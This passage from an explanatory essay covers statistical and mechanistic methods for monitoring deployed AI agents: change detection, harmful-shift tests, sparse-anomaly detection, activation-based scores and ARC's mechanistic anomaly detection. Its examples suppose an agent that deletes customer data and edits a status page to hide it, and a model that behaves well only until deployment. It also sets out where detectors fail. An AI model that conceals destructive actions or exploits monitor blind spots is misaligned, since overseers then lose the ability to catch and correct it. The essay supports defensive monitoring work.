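D(f₁‖f₀) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average evidence that each episode adds after the change. In this example it equals 0.1²/2 = 0.005. With one false alarm per million episodes, the delay is 13.8/0.005, or about 2,800 episodes, which takes about four minutes. By then the agent has carried out every action in those episodes.

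The formula is conservative for such a small change. If the company tunes the threshold to give exactly one false alarm per million episodes, a more precise calculation gives about 1,500 episodes, or a little over two minutes. A single batch test needs only 857, but running it on every 857 episodes would produce about 58 false alarms a day, compared with one for CUSUM.

Lorden and Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms if the episodes are independent and the company knows both distributions. It usually knows f₀ fairly well from the reference set, but it has to guess f₁. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses CUSUM to retire stored reasoning that an AI agent has been reusing. It shows that if the real change is so much smaller than the company guessed that the average step stays negative, the delay is still finite, but it grows as a power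 of the time between false alarms instead of as its logarithm.

In the example, this happens if the average score rises by only 0.04. A CUSUM designed for an increase of 0.1 then takes about 14,000 episodes to raise the alarm. If the company wants only one false alarm per billion episodes, the delay rises to about 89,000 episodes. For an increase of 0.1, the same limit on false alarms raises the delay only from 1,500 to 2,900. A company that worries about small changes should design the test for them, even though it will then take somewhat longer to detect large changes.

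### Checking the results all the time

Running an ordinary test on the latest data every time someone looks at the dashboard raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company tests a fresh batch every hour at the 5% level, its chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 71%. Repeated testing is still a problem if each test uses all the data collected so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations and computed an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded it when they kept checking as data came in.

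The company could divide its 10% between the checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on, so the tenth check would get about 0.01%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that under this scheme the bounds stopped tightening as the data grew. Shares that shrink more slowly worked better, but the result was still too conservative, because the correction doesn't account for how much the checks have in common.

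A better solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the agent fails on at most 2% of tasks. The odds are set so that if the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the company raises an alarm at 20 dollars, its chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 5%, even if it checks after every episode for years.

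To detect a change with such a test, the company can start a new copy at every episode and raise the alarm when any copy does. If each copy has a chance δ of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ episodes, so setting δ to one in a million gives at least a million episodes. The company doesn't have to guess f₁, but this generality usually adds some delay compared with a well-designed CUSUM.

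### Harmful and harmless changes

A valid test can still produce useless alarms, because many real changes don't matter. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a camera system whose images look different at night. Its operators don't want alarms all night. A common response is to make the detector less sensitive, but then it also misses changes they want to find.

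Cobb and Van Looveren instead let the operator name a context that may change, such as the time of day, and test whether the data differ from what is expected in that context. For example, more owls at night would not trigger an alarm, but owls in the daytime would. The database company could do the same in tax season by comparing report requests with earlier report requests. This works only for changes the operator anticipates, and naming too many of them could hide a real fault.

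Another approach is to check whether the model still works. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old examples from new ones, then select the examples it most confidently classifies as new. People label these examples, and if the original model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In one experiment, the old and new photographs showed objects from different angles. The test correctly detected a shift, but the model's accuracy didn't suffer. Estimating the accuracy this way required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample.

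*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a test that needs no labels for the new examples. It trains additional classifiers to agree with the original one on its training data but disagree with it on the new examples. If the training data determine how to classify the new examples, the additional classifiers can't disagree much without also making mistakes on the old ones. If they disagree easily, the original classifier's predictions on the new examples are probably unreliable. To put agreement first, the training gives disagreement less weight. With ten new examples, disagreeing on one counts only 1/11 as much as agreeing on one old example, so even disagreeing on all ten doesn't make up for a single error on the training data. The test outperformed earlier methods, particularly with as few as ten new examples. But it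 assumes that the correct answer to a given input stays the same, which would not be true if the company changed its rules about which tables the agent may delete.

Podkopaev and Ramdas measure harm directly. They track the model's *risk*, its average loss, which could be the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong. They compute an upper bound U on the risk in the reference set and a lower bound L_t on the risk since deployment, and raise an alarm when

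L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the company is prepared to tolerate. If the old error rate was at most 4% and the company tolerates five more percentage points, the alarm sounds once the evidence puts the new rate above 9%. The test ignores changes that leave performance intact. When they fed a digit classifier blurred, scribbled-over and shifted images, only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently did serious harm, although to the human eye it looks like the mildest of these changes.

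The more harmful a change is, the sooner this kind of test can detect it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected detection delay is shorter when average loss increases by more. This suits low-stakes monitoring, because small faults take longer to detect but do less harm per episode.

The version of the test that allows for a continually changing distribution tracks the average risk since deployment began, so a long good record can hide a new fault. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of tasks for thirty days, then starts failing on 12%. If the company's limit is 7%, the average doesn't reach it for another thirty days. Starting new copies of the test regularly, as described above, avoids most of this delay.

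### When nobody knows the right answers

Tracking risk also requires labels that show whether each task went well. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that these are usually missing when a detector has to make its decision. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with estimated ones and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates. In its experiments, this controlled false alarms without perfect error predictions. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that methods without any labels need a large number of examples and rely on assumptions that are difficult to check.

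Zhang and colleagues combine a few true labels with many from another AI model, the judge. Suppose the judge finds errors in 4% of 1,500 unlabelled answers. On another 100 answers, the judge finds errors in 3%, but people find them in 5%. The judge appears to underestimate the error rate by two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4% + (5% − 3%) = 6%. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge doesn't speed up the alarm much. A parameter therefore sets the judge's weight according to how well it has agreed with the true labels so far.

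They tested the method on a small language model that answered questions. Each step added one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones, and from step 200 they introduced questions too hard for the model. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a test that used only the labelled answers. With a stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450.

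Even so, an alarm at step 500 means the model had given 4,800 answers since the questions became harder. At the database agent's rate, that is a few minutes of traffic, but the company would need people to check 300 of those episodes almost as fast as they ran. The experiment also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is quite lenient. A stricter limit would delay the alarm.

### Changes in deployed language models

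A customer who uses a language model over the internet may not know when the provider changes it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. *You've Changed* (2025) looks for such changes by applying one of the tests above, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to psycholinguistic features of the model's text.

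Tests that send the model a fixed question can be much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends only the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the model's possible first *tokens*, the pieces of text from which it builds an answer. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the test averages ten earlier responses and ten later ones, then repeatedly splits the twenty at random to check whether the difference between the averages could be due to chance.

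This method reached an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered versions of five models, and it could often detect a single step of further training. Ten responses are enough because the probabilities barely vary while the model stays the same, so even a small alteration shifts them by more than their usual variation. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

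They then monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The monitor compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next, so a change could take up to a day to show fully. It is unknown how many of the 37 were real. Two providers declined to share details and two others didn't reply.

Many services don't reveal token probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. They set the model to choose its most likely token. This usually produces the same answer every time, but on these prompts the near-tie makes the answer vary, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Five prompts with three responses each gave an AUROC of 0.9. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight changes, one of which matched an entry in a provider's public list of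 updates. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days, which filters out brief glitches but delays confirmation by four days.

Because the question never changes, tax season can't set off this kind of alarm. But the alarm also can't detect a change in what customers ask for or in the databases the agent works on, so a company that runs agents would need to monitor real episodes as well.

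### Changes in the behaviour of agents

Real episodes are harder to test than the calculations above suggest, because those calculations treat every episode as independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier interactions can influence later ones, and lists many places where a change can begin, including users' prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal rules. A thousand nearly identical jobs from one customer provide much less evidence than a thousand jobs from different customers, so a test that counts them as a thousand independent episodes will raise too many false alarms.

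There are still few measurements of detection delay for agents. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulates an agent that gradually moves towards riskier tools. After 50 normal steps, the share of "safe" tools falls from 75% to 15% over the next 200, while the share of "boundary" tools, which the rules still allow, rises from 20% to 75%. The agent also delegates more of its work to others.

In six runs, the monitor raised its alarm within about 126 steps of the start of the change. By then, boundary tools made up roughly 55% of the agent's choices. A separate system that enforced rules on each action never intervened, because the agent broke no rule. The experiment used a simple program in place of a language model. A real agent's behaviour would vary more between episodes, so the delay could be quite different.

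## What many episodes reveal that one cannot, and the reverse

The calculations so far assumed that every episode's score shifts by the same small amount, as if a new version of the agent had become slightly careless everywhere. A fault can also affect only a few episodes, such as those in which a customer's backup uses a rare file format. The number of bad episodes and the size of their score shifts then determine whether a batch reveals the fault and whether it also reveals which episodes to stop.

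### How much a larger batch helps

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) compared different batch sizes in an early experiment with generative models, which learn how probable each possible image is. Looking for improbable images had failed badly as a way to find unfamiliar ones. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs.

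Their explanation was that the most probable outcome can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Their test therefore flags a batch if its average log-probability is too far above or below the training average. The table gives the share of batches it flagged when every image in the batch came from the new source.

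| Model and training images | New images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Letters in various fonts | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters in various fonts | 1% | 1% | 1% |

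The test also flagged 1% to 5% of unchanged batches. In the first four rows, the scores of old and new images overlap, so two images provide little evidence, but their averages become easier to tell apart as the batch grows. In the last row, the two sets of scores have almost the same distribution, so a larger batch doesn't help. Maximum mean discrepancy, which used more information about each image, flagged every batch of ten.

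### A few bad episodes among many

In a *sparse mixture*, most of the batch is normal. A share 1 − ε of the scores follows the usual bell curve with mean 0, and a small share ε follows the same curve with its mean raised by τ. A batch of a million episodes with ε = 0.001 and τ = 2 contains about 1,000 bad episodes with an average score of 2. A score of 2 is unremarkable, since about 22,700 normal episodes score higher.

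The bad episodes raise the batch average by 0.002. Chance alone moves it by about 0.001, so a test at the 5% level would detect the change only 64% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would usually miss it, because the gap between the two cumulative distributions is at most about 0.0007 and the alarm threshold is about 0.0014. Both tests depend mostly on the middle of the distribution, where a million normal scores mask the bad ones.

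### Higher criticism

The statistician John Tukey told his students a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection of results with

√N × (share significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95),

where N is the number of tests. He suggested that a value of 2 or more would mean the collection as a whole was significant. The psychologist's value is −0.43, and it would have taken 20 significant results to reach 2. Tukey called this *higher criticism*, a name he borrowed from a school of Biblical scholarship.

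The 5% level is arbitrary, and it may be a poor place to look. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, therefore search over many levels. For the database company, the procedure would be:

1. Convert each score into a p-value, the chance that a normal episode would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. If every episode is normal, the i-th smallest, p₍ᵢ₎, should be close to i/N.
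3. For each i up to N/2, compute √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
4. Take the largest of these values.

Each value in the third step measures by how many standard deviations the number of episodes above some cutoff exceeds the number expected in a clean batch. In a clean batch of a million episodes, about 1,350 score above 3, with a standard deviation of 37. In the contaminated batch, the expected number is 1,507, which is 4.3 standard deviations higher. At Tukey's 5% level, the excess is only 2.7 standard deviations.

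The best evidence comes from scores well above τ, the average score of the bad episodes. For weak signals in very large batches, Donoho and Jin show that the best cutoff is 2τ, which is 4 here. Few bad episodes score that high, but as the cutoff rises, the number of normal episodes above it falls even faster. With only a million episodes, the best cutoff is about 3.35. The difference is small, since the expected excess is 4.4 standard deviations at a cutoff of 3.35 and 4.0 at a cutoff of 4.

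Searching over many cutoffs, like running many tests, requires an alarm level higher than Tukey's 2. The smallest p-values are the main reason, and Donoho and Jin recommend skipping any below 1/N. In simulations from Donoho and Jin (2015), *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, skipping them gives an alarm level of about 3.3 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 5.0 for a 0.1% chance, compared with about 4.8 and 31 when they are included. The article also reports 100 simulations with the numbers used here (a million scores, ε = 0.001 and τ = 2), in which the statistic clearly separated contaminated batches from clean ones.

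### Knowing that a batch is bad without knowing which episodes are

The company now has good evidence that something is wrong, and wants to block the bad episodes. Suppose an episode scores 4. That score is e^(τx − τ²/2) = e⁶, or about 403, times as likely for a bad episode as for a normal one. But normal episodes outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so the odds that it is bad are 403 to 999, a probability of about 29%.

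Very high scores are stronger evidence that an episode is bad, but they are rare. The company can expect about 1.4 of the 1,000 bad episodes to score above 5, along with 0.3 normal ones. An episode is more likely bad than normal once its score passes 4.45. If the company blocks everything above that point, it stops about 7 bad episodes and 4 normal ones, and lets 993 bad episodes go ahead. That makes 997 mistakes, compared with 1,000 if it blocks nothing. Lowering the cutoff to 2 would stop half of the bad episodes, but the company would block about 45 normal episodes for each bad one.

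It may still be able to estimate how many there are. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, look for the largest group of episodes that could still pass as entirely normal. The number of episodes outside that group is a lower limit on the number of outliers, though it doesn't show which episodes they are. On particle-collision data, with batches of 10,000 events, this gave much more informative results than a standard method for picking out outliers one at a time. A limit like this would help the database company decide how many customers' backups to check.

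Their method can even find outliers that someone has deliberately made to look ordinary. In one experiment, an adversary repeatedly generated three normal examples and kept the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. Each example was unremarkable, so a company that judged each one separately would have found nothing wrong, but together their scores were bunched too closely. Five standard tests missed the outliers, while a test that first estimated how their scores were distributed detected them.

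Watermarked text from language models shows the same gap between detecting and locating. Some developers add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the choice of words, and editing removes it from part of the text. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that reliably finding even a few of the surviving watermarked tokens is harder than detecting that some survive. No rule that judges each token separately can sort every token correctly, even in very long texts, because a rule that catches the weakly marked tokens also picks up too many unmarked ones.

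### The phase diagram

Statisticians summarize these possibilities in a *phase diagram*, a map with the rarity of the bad episodes on one axis and the strength of their signal on the other. To draw it, they write

ε = N^(−β) and τ = √(2r ln N).

A larger β means that bad episodes are rarer, and a larger r means that their scores stand out more. In the example, β is 0.5 and r is about 0.14. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, give three boundaries, which become exact as N grows:

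- **Detecting the batch** requires r > β − 1/2 when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, and r > (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between 3/4 and 1.
- **Identifying most bad episodes** requires r > β.
- **Identifying all of them** requires r > (1 + √(1 − β))².

For a million episodes, the formulas give these values of τ, in standard deviations:

| Bad episodes | Detect the batch | Identify most | Identify all |
|---|---|---|---|
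| 1,000 | 0 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The zero means only that τ doesn't have to keep pace with √(ln N) as the batch grows. A real batch still needs some margin. In a case calculated in Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper, β = 0.5 and r = 0.05, which for a million episodes means 1,000 bad ones with τ of about 1.2. The expected excess is 1.6 standard deviations, below the rough alarm level of 2.3. Even with ten billion episodes, the excess is slightly below that level, although the formula implies that detection is possible with a large enough batch.

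Below the first boundary, bad episodes are undetectable because the chances of a false alarm and a miss add up to about 1 for any test, which is no better than ignoring the data. Blocking episodes based on these scores would be pointless. Collecting more of the same scores would help slowly, if at all, so the company needs a detector that scores bad episodes further from normal ones.

**Detectable but not identifiable.** Between the first two boundaries, the company can tell that the batch is bad but can identify at most a few of the bad episodes. Even the best rule for picking them out makes almost as many mistakes as blocking nothing. An alarm here is enough reason to take measures that apply to every episode, such as returning to the old version of the agent or removing its permission to delete. These measures, like any response to a batch alarm, come too late to stop the 1,000 bad episodes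 in the batch.

Above the second boundary, individual bad episodes become identifiable, and blocking them starts to make sense. If τ rises to 5 in the example, the rule with the fewest mistakes blocks about 868 of the 1,000 bad episodes and only 52 normal ones. If each bad episode destroys a database, the roughly 132 that get through leave 132 customers without their data. The company could lower the cutoff to catch more bad episodes and accept more false alarms, but nearly perfect separation requires τ to be near the third boundary. At τ = 9, the best rule makes about one mistake every six days.

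The last row of the table matters most for catastrophes. When there is only one bad episode, all three boundaries meet, so a signal strong enough to show that the batch is bad is also strong enough to identify the episode. A complicated batch test loses its advantage even before the number of bad episodes falls to one. Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper proves that, in the limit of very large batches, checking the highest score alone detects contamination over the same range as higher criticism when β is above 3/4, which means fewer than about 30 bad episodes in a million.

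### Checking suspicious episodes again

These limits apply when the company scores every episode once. Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010), in *Distilled Sensing*, show that measuring in stages can locate much weaker signals with the same total budget. Their method uses part of the budget to measure every case crudely, drops those that score below zero, and uses the next part to measure the rest. Each round removes about half of the normal cases and few of the bad ones, so later measurements can be more precise. For a million cases, the method needs six rounds.

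A simple two-stage version shows how much this can help. Suppose the company runs nine more checks on each of the roughly 23,200 episodes that score above 2, of which about 500 are bad. If the errors in those checks are independent, averaging them triples the separation, from 2 standard deviations to 6. The company can then pick out about 495 of the 500 while blocking only 3 normal episodes. This increases the total number of checks by 21%, but the first stage still misses the other 500 bad episodes.

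Independent checks are hard to get because running the same detector on the same episode again usually repeats its error. The extra checks have to use different evidence, such as the state of the customer's backup.

### One extreme episode in a normal batch

Now suppose one episode scores 8 and the other 999,999 are normal. That episode raises the average by 0.000008, while chance alone moves it by about 0.001. A test of the average at the 5% level would need about 366 such episodes in one day to have a 90% chance of raising an alarm.

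A check on the episode itself finds it at once. If normal scores follow the bell curve, a normal episode scores 8 or more about six times in 10¹⁶. At a million episodes a day, that is less than once in four million years, so the company can block the episode with almost no risk of stopping normal work.

The original version of higher criticism could also detect it, since it would produce a value of about 40,000. But the recommended version excludes p-values below one in a million, so its result doesn't reflect how extreme this score is. Excluding them is sensible when looking for many weak signals, but it is dangerous if a single strong signal could be a deletion.

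The company could ignore scores and count the catastrophes themselves, then raise an alarm when the rate goes up. But this test can't detect anything until the first catastrophe has happened, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If one episode in ten million were catastrophic, a month of thirty million episodes would average three catastrophes, or about one every ten days, but would still have a 5% chance of containing none.

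### Independent scores and a known bell curve

Both halves of this comparison assume that the scores are independent and that normal ones follow a known bell curve. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, call the basic model "highly restrictive and idealized", partly because it gives every bad episode the same τ. They extend the theory to many other distributions and find that higher criticism still detects whatever is detectable in the limit. But the company still has to know how normal episodes score, and small errors in that knowledge can have serious consequences.

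Suppose the standard deviation of normal scores is really 1.01 instead of 1. A clean batch then has about 138 more scores above 3 than the company expects. The 1,000 bad episodes added only 157, so a 1% error in the standard deviation raises the count almost as much as the fault does.

Treating nearly identical jobs as independent causes false alarms here too. If jobs come in groups of ten with the same score, the standard deviation of the number of scores above 3 is about three times what the calculation assumes. An apparent excess of 4.3 standard deviations is then only about 1.4. Donoho and Jin's 2015 article describes a version of higher criticism that accounts for correlations and can even benefit from them, but the correlations must be known or estimated accurately.

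The company can avoid assuming a bell curve by comparing each new score directly with the reference set. If m is the number of reference episodes, the *conformal p-value* of a new episode is

(1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (m + 1).

This is valid for any distribution, as long as the reference episodes are clean and normal new episodes come from the same source. But the new p-values are not independent, because they all depend on the same reference set. Magnani and colleagues point out that existing higher-criticism limits on the number of false discoveries therefore don't apply here.

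*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) adds that the approach may lose power when signals are strong but sparse, which describes a single catastrophic episode. With thirty million reference episodes, the smallest possible p-value is about one in thirty million, whether the new score is 6, 8 or 80. At a million episodes a day, about one normal episode a month will score higher than the entire reference set. The estimate of less than one false alarm in four million years assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and a reference set of this size cannot confirm it.

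## How a single episode is scored as normal or anomalous

So far we have assumed that the database company has an anomaly score for every episode. One way to compute the score is to look inside the model.

### Measuring distance inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called *activations*, which anyone running the model can record. The company first collects a *trusted set* of reference episodes that people have checked. It records the activations in each trusted episode, for instance at the last token before the agent acts, then measures how far a new episode's activations are from those in the trusted set.

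Ordinary distance is a poor measure, because some activations vary more than others and many rise and fall together. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for both. From the trusted set, the company computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how closely each pair moves together. The distance d of a new episode with activations x is then given by

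d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose there are only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first is high when the agent is about to delete something, and the second is high when it has found a recent backup. The agent normally looks for a backup before it deletes anything, so the two have a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

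For an episode at (1, 1), a deletion with a backup, d² is 0.2/0.19 and the distance is about 1.0. For an episode at (1, −1), a deletion without a backup, d² is 3.8/0.19 = 20 and the distance is about 4.5. If the activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, only about one normal episode in 22,000 lies at least as far out as the second, even though both points are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance and neither coordinate is unusual by itself.

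Real activations rarely have such clear meanings, and there are many more of them. Each layer of a model with seven or eight billion parameters may have 4,096. If they follow a bell curve, the squared distance of a normal episode averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The missing backup would raise it by about 18, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The score works best for anomalies that change many activations at once.

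An obvious shortcut is to keep only the directions in which the trusted episodes vary most. In the example, that would discard the evidence. Deletions and backups usually go together, so the direction that reveals a missing backup is the one that varies least. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, from a nonprofit research group, reports that the shortcut lowered the mean AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796 in tests on one language model. (MAD is short for mechanistic anomaly detection.)

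The Mahalanobis distance also treats the trusted set as a single cluster. If half the episodes write reports and half reorganise tables, the mean may lie between two clusters, and a strange episode there gets a low score. The *local outlier factor* avoids this by using only the nearest trusted episodes. If those neighbours are about 0.1 apart and the new episode is 0.5 away from them, its score is about 5, while a normal episode scores about 1.

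### Asking whether the usual explanation still applies

Either score can flag a request in Icelandic that the agent handles well, because the activations differ for a harmless reason. In the 2022 ARC essay that proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, Paul Christiano suggests comparing the reasons for a model's output instead.

In his example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show. In every trusted case, the cameras show the diamond because it really is there. The explanation for the model's predictions might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same from one frame to the next.

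Now a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it, because the picture stays the same only because the thief carefully made it match. Christiano thinks this would be true even of an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances can't rearrange it. The thief has caused a very large disturbance and designed it to leave everything looking the same.

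The database company could ask a similar question about its status page. The page normally reports that a customer's data are intact because they are. If the agent deletes the data and edits the page, it still reports that the data are intact, but only because of the edit.

Christiano generalises this by describing the behaviour as a number f(x), such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, f varies around its average E[f], and the explanation accounts for that variation. For a new case x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for.

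### Leaving out the suspicious causes

A behaviour can have many causes, and tampering may be one of them even in a carefully prepared trusted set. Christiano therefore proposes a cautious test:

1. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour that tampering could account for in the trusted set.
2. Consider every *sub-explanation* that leaves out some causes but still covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. Any of these might be the full list of good causes.
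3. Find the one that explains the least of the new case, and raise an alarm if it fails to explain it.

Suppose the diamond appears safe for these reasons:

| Cause | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock stops a thief | 8% |
| A guard stops a thief | 1.5% |
| Someone has tampered with the cameras | 0.5% |

With ε at 1%, a sub-explanation may leave out tampering, since the other causes cover 99.5% of cases. That sub-explanation doesn't explain a new case of tampering, so the alarm sounds. No sub-explanation may leave out the guard, because coverage would fall to 98.5%. There is therefore no alarm when the guard stops a thief. With ε at 2%, the guard's success would cause a false alarm, and with ε at 0.1%, tampering would go undetected.

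So the test works only if tampering is rarer than every good cause, which the database company would find hard to arrange. If one trusted episode in a million is catastrophic, ε has to be at least one in a million. Suppose the agent also has 1,000 legitimate ways of working that each occur about once in a million episodes. A sub-explanation could leave out any one of them, so all of them would cause false alarms, about 1,000 a day in total.

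Christiano considers an extreme version of this problem, with a billion equally common causes and an ε of one in a billion. He thinks such false alarms are manageable, and suggests making ε smaller or asking the AI for plans that work for the usual mix of reasons. But a smaller ε requires a cleaner trusted set.

Each sub-explanation must also leave out whole causes. If someone could choose individual cases instead, they could tailor a sub-explanation to any new case, and the result would be meaningless.

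### The search for a definition of "explanation"

Christiano acknowledged in 2022 that ARC had no adequate notion of an explanation. The group was trying to develop *heuristic arguments*, which estimate what a computation will do without proving it. For example, someone might estimate how often two events coincide by assuming they are independent, then revise the estimate if they find a connection.

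ARC also studied an easier problem, in which an anomaly is clearly defined. Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, describes it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Developers trust a slow model T and train a faster model U to give the same answers, but they worry that U may behave well only until it is deployed. An anomaly is any case in which U's answer differs from the one T would give, and the detector has to notice it without running T.

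Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this. Suppose T searches every possible continuation of a chess game and U is a strong chess-playing neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to steps in the search.

In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. For one simple type of network, ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output from the weights. On typical random weights, this is more efficient than running the network on random inputs. But an average doesn't show whether a particular output came about in the usual way.

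By 2026 mechanistic anomaly detection had become an optional part of ARC's plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of ARC describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He says nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, although many of his colleagues still think it possible.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for what neural networks do, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

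Other researchers are trying to explain networks piece by piece. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire estimates from a sample of 500 neurons that about 70% of those in an early language model have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this approach can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless might be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another. A detector for rare catastrophes needs to catch such combinations.

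### Experiments with quirky models

Since nobody can yet compute these explanations, experimenters use substitutes such as the Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues compared many of these substitutes on their "quirky" models, which answer correctly for some names and use a faulty rule for others. The faulty rule for addition adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14.

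They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on a dozen sets of questions, including arithmetic, city populations and whether a text is positive or negative in sentiment. An earlier version of the experiment used only two names, Alice for correct answers and Bob for faulty ones. EleutherAI's detectors reached a mean AUROC of 0.95 on that version, but a detector could succeed just by reacting to the word "Bob".

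The new version had sixteen names of each kind. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set contained only hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. Every test question differed from the trusted ones in name, difficulty and content, even when the model answered it normally. A good detector had to ignore these differences and react only to the faulty rule. On Mistral, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

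In the online setting, which Johnston and colleagues compare to high-stakes monitoring, the detector learned only from the trusted examples before scoring new ones. In the offline setting, it could also learn from the test examples, without labels showing which were faulty.

The best offline method, *quantum entropy*, rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test examples vary more. All the faulty answers to a set of questions come from one rule, so they tend to push the activations in the same direction, which makes that direction stand out. EleutherAI points out that the offline problem might be no easier than the online one if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples, because each anomaly could then be of a new kind, as a company's first catastrophic deletion would be.

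On Mistral, the best mean AUROC was 0.936 offline and 0.852 online. Plain Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.816 online, and the local outlier factor reached 0.846. On Llama, the best results were 0.791 offline and 0.762 online. We can infer little from an AUROC of 0.852 about whether a detector could pick one deletion out of a million episodes.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the AUROC for quantum entropy offline and for the best online method on each task, with the scores from different layers combined.

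| Questions | Mistral, offline | Mistral, online | Llama, offline | Llama, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.64 | 0.64 | rule not learned | rule not learned |

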